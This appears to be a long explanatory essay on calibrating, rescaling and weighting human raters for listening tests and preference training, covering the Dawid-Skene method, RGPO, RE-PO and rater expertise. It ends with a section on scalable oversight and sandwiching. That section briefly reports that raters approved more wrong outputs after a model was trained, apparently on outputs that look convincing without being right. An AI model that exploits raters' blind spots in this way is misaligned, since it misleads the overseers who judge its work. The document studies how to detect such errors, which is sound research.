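Knowing the term didn't affect the students' ability to identify the hidden reference, but it did change what their grades meant, because an anchor can fix the scale only if listeners grade it by its sound. With eight people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but Dick and colleagues suggest that organisers shouldn't draw listeners' attention to the anchors.

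### Training readers

Feedback can improve raters of text too. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of passages of about 100 words to 254 Czech speakers. In each pair, one passage was written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, both continuing the same text, and participants had to pick the human one. Those who learned the answer after every pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each further pair for participants who got immediate feedback, but didn't rise for the others.

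Feedback seems to have worked mainly by correcting bad rules of thumb. People without it tended to assume that a human had written the more readable passage, and several were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken strategy. Their most confident answers were less accurate than chance. With feedback, nobody was consistently wrong, and the most confident answers were usually right.

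Lack of experience can also make raters overconfident. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that people who rarely or never used language models were poor at recognising AI-written articles but felt sure of their answers. Frequent users were accurate without feedback during the study, so they may have learned to spot AI writing through ordinary use.

These studies tested whether people could tell who wrote a text, which has a definite answer, rather than which text was better. A company could use control pairs to give raters similar feedback on faults. It would need to reserve other pairs for testing, because raters may remember the answers they have seen. Milička and colleagues tested people in a single session with one model's writing, so the improvement may not last or carry over to another model.

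Raters can calibrate without an answer key by discussing their disagreements. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two people sorted remarks from supportive conversations into nine categories based on psychological defence mechanisms. After each of four practice rounds, they met to discuss disagreements and update the guidelines. Their agreement, measured by kappa, went from 0.50 to 0.43, then to 0.64 and 0.67. They had learned to apply the categories more consistently, but higher agreement doesn't show that they had become better at recognising defence mechanisms.

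### Putting grades on one scale

Even experts use the same scale differently. In *ODAQ*, Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the dataset's original listeners in Germany and the United States. The American panel graded the filtered anchors about 6 to 12 points higher. The researchers suggest that German and English speakers may understand the scale's verbal labels differently. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two panels' average grades for spectral holes matched almost perfectly at every quality level.

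ITU-R allows organisers to remove the descriptions from the BS.1116 scale and leave only the numbers. They must then normalise each listener's grades, which means rescaling them to the average and spread of the whole panel:

Z = ((x − listener's mean) / listener's standard deviation) × panel's standard deviation + panel's mean,

where x is the original grade, Z is the rescaled grade, and all the means and standard deviations come from the same session. This resembles the z-transform that aligned experienced and inexperienced listeners in the codec tests, but it treats each listener separately.

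Suppose a panel consists of one generous listener and one harsh one, and they grade three codecs:

| | Codec A | Codec B | Codec C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous listener | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Harsh listener | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Either listener, rescaled | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

A harsh listener and a generous one can have identical grades after rescaling. If they heard the same damage and differed only in how they used the numbers, rescaling loses nothing of value. But if the harsh listener heard pre-echo that the generous one missed, rescaling removes any sign of it. Rescaled grades also can't show whether a codec is good in absolute terms, though ITU-R warns that grades from a scale without descriptions don't support that kind of conclusion anyway.

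Rescaling can also distort scores when raters grade different items. A rater who receives only bad outputs will have a low average, and rescaling will raise it to the panel's average as if the rater had been too strict.

Rescaling all listeners' grades to the same standard deviation most distorts the grades of those who can't hear the fault. Tom, the invented listener who gave every version 60 or 62 at random, has a standard deviation of about 1. The standard deviation for Tom, Ines and Raj together is about 19, so rescaling to it would stretch Tom's random two-point differences to about 36 points. His grades would then have the same spread as those of Ines, who could hear four levels of quality. Organisers therefore need to check whether listeners can hear differences in quality before rescaling their grades.

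### Recovering the strength of a preference

A choice between two outputs avoids these differences in scale. The generous and harsh listeners would both choose codec C over codec B, and codec B over codec A. But the choice doesn't record how much better the rater thought the chosen output was. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate this difference from the share of raters who choose each output, but a single label isn't enough to calculate that share.

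ResponseRank, introduced by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses signals such as response time to infer how strongly a rater prefers one option. People often choose faster when they have a strong preference. Because some people read more slowly, the method compares response times only within a group, such as the choices of one rater. It ranks these choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking, with larger gaps between the two options' scores for faster choices.

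Suppose a rater makes one quick choice and one slow one, and the reward model gives the chosen output a lead of g₁ in the quick pair and g₂ in the slow pair. The method adds a dummy entry with a lead of 0 at the bottom of the ranking. The model's probability for the whole ranking is

e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1).

If g₁ is 1.7 and g₂ is 0.5, the probability is 42%. Swapping the two leads lowers it to 17%, so training favours the larger lead for the quick choice. The dummy entry penalises the model for scoring the rejected output higher. If a group contains only one choice, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability.

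In simulations, ResponseRank matched the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. Response time didn't help on MultiPref, the dataset with two crowdworkers and two graduates per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues think this may be because the recorded times included writing justifications and answering other extra questions. Using raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

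Agreement among the four raters worked much better as a signal of strength. Using it raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the standard method's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. This version didn't need to group the choices by rater, so the part of the method meant to handle differences between raters has not yet been shown to work on real text.

Agreement can also mislead when raters make the same mistake, because the method then treats the wrong choice as one of the strongest preferences in the dataset. Response time has the same weakness, since a rater who misses a flaw in an output has no reason to hesitate.

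### Rubrics written by experts

Raters may also disagree about what they are supposed to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater could take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical.

A rubric replaces the broad question with specific ones. A rubric written by experts can also help graders notice faults they would otherwise overlook. Someone without medical training may like a calm, friendly answer about chest pain and not notice that it never mentions emergency care. If the rubric includes the question "Does the answer tell the user to seek emergency care?", the same person can easily check.

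HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses this approach to assess medical answers. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the data that OpenAI collected to check this grader. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria.

HealthBench uses macro F1 to measure how well a grader agrees with physicians. The F1 score for each verdict, "met" or "not met", combines the share of the grader's uses of that verdict that were right with the share of the physicians' uses that the grader matched. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of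 only about 0.43.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 when it repeated the check on 3,000 sampled cases. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1 can therefore stand in for an additional physician on these criteria, though it may make different mistakes.

The physicians' disagreements had little to do with personal strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician was grading and 15.8% to which criterion they were applying. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case and on chance. Rescaling each physician's verdicts would therefore have achieved almost nothing. The odds of a split verdict were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made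 no difference. Clearer test conversations should help only slightly, because missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation.

Agreement measured on one model's answers may not carry over to another's. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians applied the same criteria to answers from various models. The groups agreed poorly (a macro F1 below 0.6) on about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on more than 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

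Specific criteria work better than general principles. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated grader for personal health advice that applied detailed yes-or-no criteria had a kappa of 0.79 with a panel of six experts, compared with 0.43 for a grader that applied broad principles. Who writes the criteria also matters. *RubricBench* (2026) found that automated judges did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with rubrics written by people, and that extra computation didn't close the gap. A judge that tends to overlook a fault will probably leave it out of its own rubric.

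Graders who use the same rubric may still need calibration, even when their average scores are close. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts and the model GPT-4.1 mini rated how well research answers covered each rubric item on a scale from 0 to 4. Their averages differed by only 0.11, but the model judged an item "completely" covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts.

Rubrics also depend on knowledge that their authors may not think to write down. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), one of the researchers applied rubrics without having spoken to the community members who informed them. This person took one criterion to rule out any embellishment, which its author hadn't intended. Examples of acceptable and unacceptable images might have prevented the mistake.

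Better rubric wording won't always make up for a lack of expertise. A lay rater whose rubric says to look for an unsafe database query still has to recognise one. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), two groups of people agreed on 90.4% of rubric items for research answers and records of AI coding sessions, but a coding session could run to 180 turns, and the raters had to understand Python and Linux to check it.

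### Raters who change over time

Raters can also drift after training as they get tired, pick up habits, or react to the material they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could change what raters reward. For example, people who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice.

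If a share f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall share of choices for that answer rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall share rises by 3 points. An increase from 50% to 53% puts the comforting answer's fitted score 0.12 above the other answer's. Training then multiplies the comforting answer's odds by e^(0.12/τ), or about 1.6 when τ is 0.25.

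Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and it would add less information than hiring the same number of independent raters. If raters work in clusters of 200 and judgements within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, without data from preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, whose work only partly overlaps with preference rating. Their audit would check whether a rater's choices change during a session and over longer periods, especially on distressing prompts. It would also check whether many raters change at once after an event such as a new policy. It would have to adjust for changes in the topics, the model and the instructions. If choices stayed stable after these adjustments,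 the hypothesis would be weaker.

A company could make the audit easier by giving raters the same pairs again several weeks later. The outputs would be identical, so a consistent change in the ratings in one direction would have to come from the raters or their instructions.

### Answers without opinions

Some raters have no stable judgement to calibrate. Political scientists call answers given without a settled opinion non-attitudes, after a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to the same political question at different times were almost unrelated. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in the PRISM dataset, where some people had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 comparisons (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Rescaling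 corrects for raters who are consistently too strict or too generous, so it can't help when a rater has no stable view.

The same researchers' best-known result, that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, is less secure. It comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States scored how harmful various requests to an AI were. The researchers split the raters at the median level of inconsistency and simulated panels of five. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent half, and 11 flipped with only the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%, but their sum is almost exactly that share of 150 requests. If the researchers added the two counts, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts.

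The 13.2-point shift in average ratings also needs correcting. It is the gap between the two halves of the panel, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half that amount.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. For each rater, it divides the variance of their scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of their scores, rather than comparing their scores on repeated items. But requests within a theme can differ greatly. A careful rater might give 5 to a question about securing one's own account and 95 to a request for help with stalking someone, and would be counted as inconsistent. Someone who gave every privacy request a 60 would look consistent. The filter may therefore have removed some raters for telling items apart, which is the skill ITU-R calls discrimination.

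Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty. A company could then send those pairs to an expert instead of training on a guess. This works only for raters who know they can't judge. None of the programmers who missed most of the security differences reported low confidence, and the Czech readers without feedback did worst when they felt most certain.

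## Weighting raters who differ in expertise

Raters who don't realise they have missed a fault won't answer "unsure". A company can still use their labels while giving more weight to better raters, if it can identify them. Most methods judge raters by how often they agree with everyone else. This works when raters make mistakes at random, but when most of them make the same mistake, the raters who avoid it get the least weight.

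### One number for each rater

The simplest method adds a number β for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

All raters share the scores r, and β sets how closely a rater's choices follow them. A rater with a β of 0 is equally likely to pick either output. A β of 1 gives the ordinary formula, in which the rater picks an output that leads by one point 73% of the time. That rises to 95% with a β of 3 and falls to 55% with a β of 0.2. Doubling every score and halving every β gives the same probabilities, so engineers have to fix the scale, for example by making the average β equal to 1.

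When raters disagree about a pair, their β values act as weights. Suppose that A and B are one point apart and equally likely to be ahead. Each rater's vote multiplies the odds that their choice is ahead by e^β. If one rater with a β of 3 chooses A and two with a β of 1 choose B, the odds in favour of A are e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7 to 1.

With any positive β, a rater chooses the higher-scoring output more than half the time, so a low β can describe a noisy rater, but no positive β can describe one who reliably prefers the wrong answer. If most raters choose a polished wrong answer, the formula can fit their choices only by giving that answer the higher score. A lone rater who chose correctly then appears wrong and gets a low β.

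A negative β would describe raters who prefer the wrong answer, but it would apply to every pair they judge. It would therefore predict that naive raters get ordinary pairs wrong, when most of them get those pairs right.

### Estimating the raters and the answers together

A company seldom knows either β or the right answers in advance. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates and the right answers at the same time, using only the labels. Several raters have to label each pair. The method then works like this:

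1. Guess the right answer for each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each rater. The table gives the share of "A", "B" and "tie" labels from that rater when the answer is A, when it is B and when it is a tie.
3. Use the tables to update the answers. For each possible answer to a pair, multiply how common that answer is overall by the probability that these raters would then give these labels. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
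4. Draw up the tables again using the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the tables show that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first rater chooses A and the others choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4,

so A has a probability of 80% despite losing the vote. In general, the vote of a rater who is right with probability q has a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)). That is 2.2 for the first rater and 0.4 for each of the others.

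The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If they do, then when many raters agree, it is most likely because they are right, and agreement is a reasonable substitute for accuracy. Like eGauge in listening tests, the method needs no answer key, and it can't verify that the answer raters agree on is true.

### Two versions for language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene method to preference pairs. Their Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) trains the generator on the estimated answers and drops pairs whose likeliest answer is a tie. It also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If H is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, the pair's weight is

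½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1).

With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split gets 0.59 and a 2–2 split gets 0.50.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on labels from real raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained two models with three preference methods, with and without RGPO, and compared the results on two benchmarks where a language model judges the answers. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. For Llama 3 trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%.

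Most of that gain came from the estimated answers. Without them the win rate was 35.8%, and without the weights for agreement it was 37.5%. But the gain may have come from leaving out disputed pairs, which may help whoever the raters are, rather than from knowing which raters were reliable. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so it left out many more of these pairs. Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that dropped labels whose raters had said they were unsure. It did less well, but it removed only 4% of the labels, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

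Huang and colleagues' results on HelpSteer2 raise the same doubt. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so they used each label's position in the list, treating all the third labels, for example, as one person's. They take the gains as evidence that the positions carry information about the raters, but dropping disputed pairs could also explain the gains.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, describe a version that doesn't need several labels for each pair, because it uses the model in training to guess the right answer. Let p be the model's current probability that the chosen output really is better, and let η be the estimated share of the rater's labels that are right. The probability that this label is right is

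w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training treats each label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. It then moves each rater's η towards the average w of that rater's labels.

If η is 0.9 and the model gives both outputs an equal chance of being better, w is 0.9. If the model gives the chosen output only a 5% chance (p = 0.05), w falls to 0.32. The label still pulls the model towards the rater's choice as long as η is above one half, but the strength of that pull is w − p, here 0.27, compared with 1 − p, or 0.95, in ordinary DPO. In this case, RE-PO therefore weakens a label that contradicts the model by more than two-thirds.

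This is useful when the label is an accidental mistake. One prompt in the training data asked for only a number from 1 to 14. The "chosen" response gave the right number but then invented and answered a long series of questions, while the rejected one gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that the label was right.

On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama 3's adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%. It gave most raters an η close to 1 and a minority much lower values. The largest gains, of up to seven points, came on data without rater identities. RE-PO treated all of those labels as coming from one person, so the gains came from finding bad labels, not from telling raters apart.

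Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate η approaches a rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities are already correct. When they simulated one or two raters by adding noise to copies of a dataset, the estimates closely followed the true values. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause RE-PO to give high weight to wrong labels. A model that favors polished outputs, as naive raters do, has this problem on the pairs where an expert's label matters most.

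Neither set of benchmark results would show whether weighting had suppressed the experts' labels. In the earlier comparison on MultiPref, three language model judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with graduates. A judge with a similar tendency might have scored the trained model higher if the experts' labels had been suppressed.

### Four naive raters and one expert

Suppose four naive raters and one expert label the same 100 pairs. All five are right on 80. In each of the other 20, the more polished output has a fault that only the expert notices, and the four naive raters choose that output. The majority is wrong on those 20 pairs. Each naive rater agrees with the majority on all 100 pairs, while the expert agrees with it on 80.

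To turn these counts into weights, the company can add one to each count, so that a perfect record doesn't produce an infinite weight:

weight = ln((agreements + 1) / (disagreements + 1)).

Each naive rater gets a weight of ln 101 ≈ 4.6, and the expert gets ln(81/21) ≈ 1.35. On the 20 hard pairs, the naive raters' combined weight is about 18.5 against the expert's 1.35, so the odds in favour of the faulty output are 27 million to one. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the updated answers are the same as the original guesses.

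Starting from the expert's answers doesn't help either. The expert then has a weight of 4.6 and each naive rater has 1.35, but the four naive raters together have 5.4, so they still outvote the expert on the hard pairs. Further rounds lead back to the majority's answers. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, four people would almost never make the same 20 mistakes, so the calculation attributes the mistakes to the expert.

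Now suppose the company gives all five raters 20 control pairs with the same kind of fault. The expert gets all 20 right and the naive raters get all 20 wrong. On these pairs, the expert's weight is ln 21 ≈ 3.0 and each naive rater's is −3.0. The company has to keep this score separate from the score on the original 100 pairs. If it combined them, every rater would have 100 right and 20 wrong, all five would have the same weight, and the expert would still lose 4–1.

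### Reversing votes or ignoring them

A negative weight makes a vote for A count as evidence for B. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can reverse votes in this way. It uses the formula with β but allows β to be negative, and it learns each rater's β together with the scores. β rises for raters who agree with the current scores, moves towards zero for those whose choices are unrelated to the scores, and becomes negative for those who consistently contradict them.

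The labels alone can't show whether the scores are reversed. Changing the sign of every score and every β gives the same probabilities, so three reliable raters and one contrary one can produce the same labels as three contrary raters and one reliable one. Hosseini and colleagues start with all the scores at zero and all the raters equal, which lets the larger group set the direction. In simulations, the scores came out in the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one contrary one, but in none of the runs with one reliable rater and three contrary ones.

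Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that learned from four simulated raters, one of whom tended to prefer the worse behaviour. The method worked well when most raters were reliable. On one task, robots trained with it succeeded about 85% of the time, while those trained with equal weights hardly ever did. The method can learn from a rater who is always contrary by reversing their labels, but it gave little weight to raters who were contrary only some of the time.

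The naive raters in the 100-pair example are contrary only on the hard pairs. They are right on 80% of all pairs and are in the majority, so a method with one β per rater would treat them as reliable. A company that knows their score on the hard control pairs could reverse their votes on hard pairs, but ignoring those votes would be better.

The naive raters choose the polished output, and on the control pairs the polished output was always the faulty one. Reversing their votes would reward the less polished output whether or not the polished one had a fault. If the fault were in the plainer output, the naive raters would choose correctly, and reversing their votes would produce the wrong label. A generator trained on the reversed labels could learn to write untidy code instead of secure code.

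The four votes also come from the same habit, so they provide much less evidence than four independent votes. Counting each at full weight, whether as cast or reversed, makes the result look far more certain than it is. Raters can also learn, and if one of the four starts to notice the fault, reversing that rater's votes would make correct votes wrong.

Using the negative weights on the 80 easy pairs would be worse still. The four reversed votes would have a combined weight of about 12 against the expert's 3, so the company would get all 80 wrong.

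The company can avoid these problems by setting negative weights to zero. The expert then decides the hard pairs alone, at odds of 21 to 1, and the naive raters keep their positive weights on the easy ones. Reversing a rater's labels makes sense when the rater is wrong about every kind of pair, for example because they misread the instructions and have been marking the worse output.

### Expertise that depends on the pair

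The weights in this example depend on both the rater and the kind of pair. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical survey, also criticize using a single β, because a rater may be highly reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. They describe newer models in which β varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

The idea of weighting raters by expertise is older than preference training. In *Modeling annotator expertise*, Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010) developed a model that estimates both the correct labels and how each rater's accuracy varies from item to item. They found that expertise varied in real labelling tasks, and that their model had clear advantages over methods that assumed each rater had a fixed level of skill.

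A more detailed model doesn't fix shared errors if it learns from the labels alone. In the 100-pair example, it could separate the 20 hard pairs from the rest and score the raters on them separately. But the expert disagrees with the majority on all 20, so the expert's weight there would be −3.0 and each naive rater's would be +3.0, the exact opposite of what the control pairs show.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, measured how much a system could gain from knowing each rater's speciality. They simulated four raters, each with a β that was highest for one kind of behaviour and fell off on either side in a bell curve. A program learned two tasks from the raters' choices between pairs of behaviours: balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. When each pair went to a random rater, the average final scores were 396 for balancing and 259 for walking.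 When each pair went to the rater with the highest β for it, the averages were 756 and 890. Each average comes from five runs, and the balancing scores varied so much that only the walking result is clear.

Some pairs required more than one speciality to compare, so no rater judged them well. For example, if one program had a security hole and the other misused a statistical method, a security specialist and a statistician would each notice only one of the flaws. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried choosing pairs of similar behaviours instead. This helped a little on the walking task, but it helped on the pole task only when they also favoured pairs on which several reward models disagreed.

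The program in these tests had each rater's true β for every pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this wouldn't be feasible with real people, whose expertise isn't directly visible. A company could roughly estimate that expertise by using separate control pairs for each kind of fault.

In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal and colleagues focus on pairs that raters judge poorly. They adjust the Bradley-Terry model to account for how likely a rater's label is to match what the rater actually values. For example, someone who values accuracy may still choose a false answer because they don't know enough to recognise it. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

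A simple adjustment would give each pair its own β, with low values for pairs that are hard to judge. Labels on those pairs then change the scores less, and the reward model learns mainly from pairs that raters can judge. If raters reject false statements in the easy pairs, the model may learn to mark down false statements in general, including those that raters missed in the hard pairs.

A β of this kind can backfire if the reward model learns nothing about the hard pairs from the easy ones. When 80% of raters choose a polished wrong answer and β is 1, the wrong answer's fitted lead is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. When β is 0.2, the formula predicts choices closer to 50–50 for the same lead, so fitting the same 80% takes a lead of 1.39 / 0.2 ≈ 6.9. Multiplying the loss on hard pairs by a small number would reduce their influence without increasing the lead. Both adjustments depend only on the pair, so they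 discount the expert's label as much as everyone else's.

### Choosing whom to ask

A company that knows how its raters differ can also use this information to decide which rater to pay for a label. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) models this choice as a Hidden Utility Bandit. At each step, a system either takes an action, which earns a reward it can't see, or pays a rater to compare two possible outcomes. The raters all have the same preferences but differ in β and price.

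Active Teacher Selection tracks the probability of each possible set of rewards. Before each step, it simulates the possible results of each action or question, then picks the option with the highest expected return. It therefore queries a rater only when the answer seems likely to improve its later decisions.

In the main simulation, the system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. The professors' β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. Active Teacher Selection earned more reward than strategies that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random. With random picks, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

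The fixed-period strategies were weak baselines because they relied on the middle professor. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the most and least relevant kinds of paper are seven points apart, so a professor with a β of 0.01 picks the better one only 51.7% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "raters" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test, priced from $1.20 to $62. Active Teacher Selection identified the best vaccine while paying for few tests. A strategy that chose vaccines at random and never tested anybody earned slightly more during the trial but didn't learn which vaccine was best.

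The most precise rater isn't always the most informative. Someone who always picks the better output gives the same answer whether it is slightly better or far better. A noisier rater makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the share of mistakes shows how large the gap is. Under the formula with β, the information that one label gives about the gap is

β² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the probability that the rater picks the better output.

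| Gap between the outputs | Information from a rater with β = 1 | Information from a rater with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The precise rater's label is about eight times as informative as the cheaper rater's when the outputs are close, but only about a fifth as informative when they are far apart. If the precise rater costs ten times as much, the cheaper one provides more information per dollar however far apart the outputs are. This holds only if the cheaper rater is merely noisy. If the cheaper rater can't see the fault, their label provides no information about it. A system that has the wrong β for such raters could spend its whole budget on them.

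Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β when it isn't known. Each rater judges the same pair of outputs repeatedly, and ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the rater picks the better output, gives their β on a common scale. The company has to know which output is better, so it needs a control pair in which one output has the kind of fault that matters.

### An expert or an eccentric

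Suppose the fifth rater in the 100-pair example always chooses the shorter output, which is better on 80 pairs and worse on the other 20. This rater disagrees with the majority exactly as often as the expert did and gets the same weight of 1.35, although this time the majority is right.

On 20 control pairs with outputs of equal length, the eccentric would have to guess. With ten right answers the weight is ln(11/11) = 0, compared with 3.0 for the expert. The methods differ in what they would need to make the same distinction:

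| Source | Raters in the tests | What it would take to recognise a lone expert |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Real | Control pairs, with a separate error table for each kind of fault |
| Cao and colleagues | Real and simulated | A model that already scores the faulty output lower, or control pairs |
| Yan and colleagues | Real labelling tasks | Known answers for the kind of item on which the expert stands alone |
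| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Simulated | Each rater's β for each kind of pair |
| *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* | Annotators likely to misjudge the outputs | An estimate of how well each rater judges each pair |
| Freedman and colleagues | Simulated | Each rater's β on the fault in question; the method assumes that nobody has eccentric tastes |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated | An outside check on which way round the scores should be, and a separate β for each kind of pair |

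Control pairs can supply most of this information, but the company also has to know which of its ordinary pairs contain the fault. The raters' written reasons can help identify them. An expert might write that a program pastes the user's text into a database query, while the eccentric would say that the other output was too long. The company can then send the pairs that drew a specific complaint to a second expert. At $10 a label, checking 20 such pairs costs $200, compared with $1,000 for all 100.

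## Oversight when even experts miss the error

Control pairs, golden sets and weights all rely on someone who can detect the fault. Expert raters for a fault are people who have shown that they can detect it, so a fault that nobody has noticed has no expert raters, even if leading specialists have looked at the output. A company can't write a control pair for that fault, and the specialists' labels favour whichever output looks better on other grounds, just as naive raters' labels do.

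Some faults escape everyone because the work is too long or too hard to follow. Others are easy to notice once someone points them out, like the whistle that 60 listeners missed in Swedish Radio's tests.

Both problems become more common as models catch up with the people who check them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports tests of public models by METR, an evaluation organisation that measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, on METR's original tasks, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. METR has now added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and a reviewer who has only an hour can't retrace work that would take a person a week.

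Models have improved fastest where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning then needs no raters. They are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reports. On such tasks the reward still has to come from people, or from models trained on their choices. In a study by Wen and colleagues, raters already approved more wrong outputs after the model was trained than before. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise models on work that their supervisors can't reliably judge unaided.

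### Sandwiching

Researchers can't tell whether an oversight method works unless they know which of the model's answers are right. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using the oversight method being tested but no help from the experts or their writings. Once the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, they stop, and the experts examine the results to decide whether they were right.

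Cotra gave the example of testing whether people with no medical training could get a model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical book.

In sandwiching, the experts' verdict serves the same purpose as the hidden reference in a listening test. Non-experts work without seeing it, and researchers then compare their answers with it to see whether they could detect the errors. Unlike an original recording, which is correct by definition, the experts' verdict can be wrong. Sandwiching also requires a task that some people can still judge, so researchers have to argue that a method that worked on that task will also work on tasks nobody can judge.

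In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One group took MMLU, a set of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other took QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used, with five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words.

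| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined answers, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants learned to cross-examine the assistant. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. On MMLU, some turned each option into a true-or-false question and asked each one in a new conversation to see whether the assistant contradicted itself.

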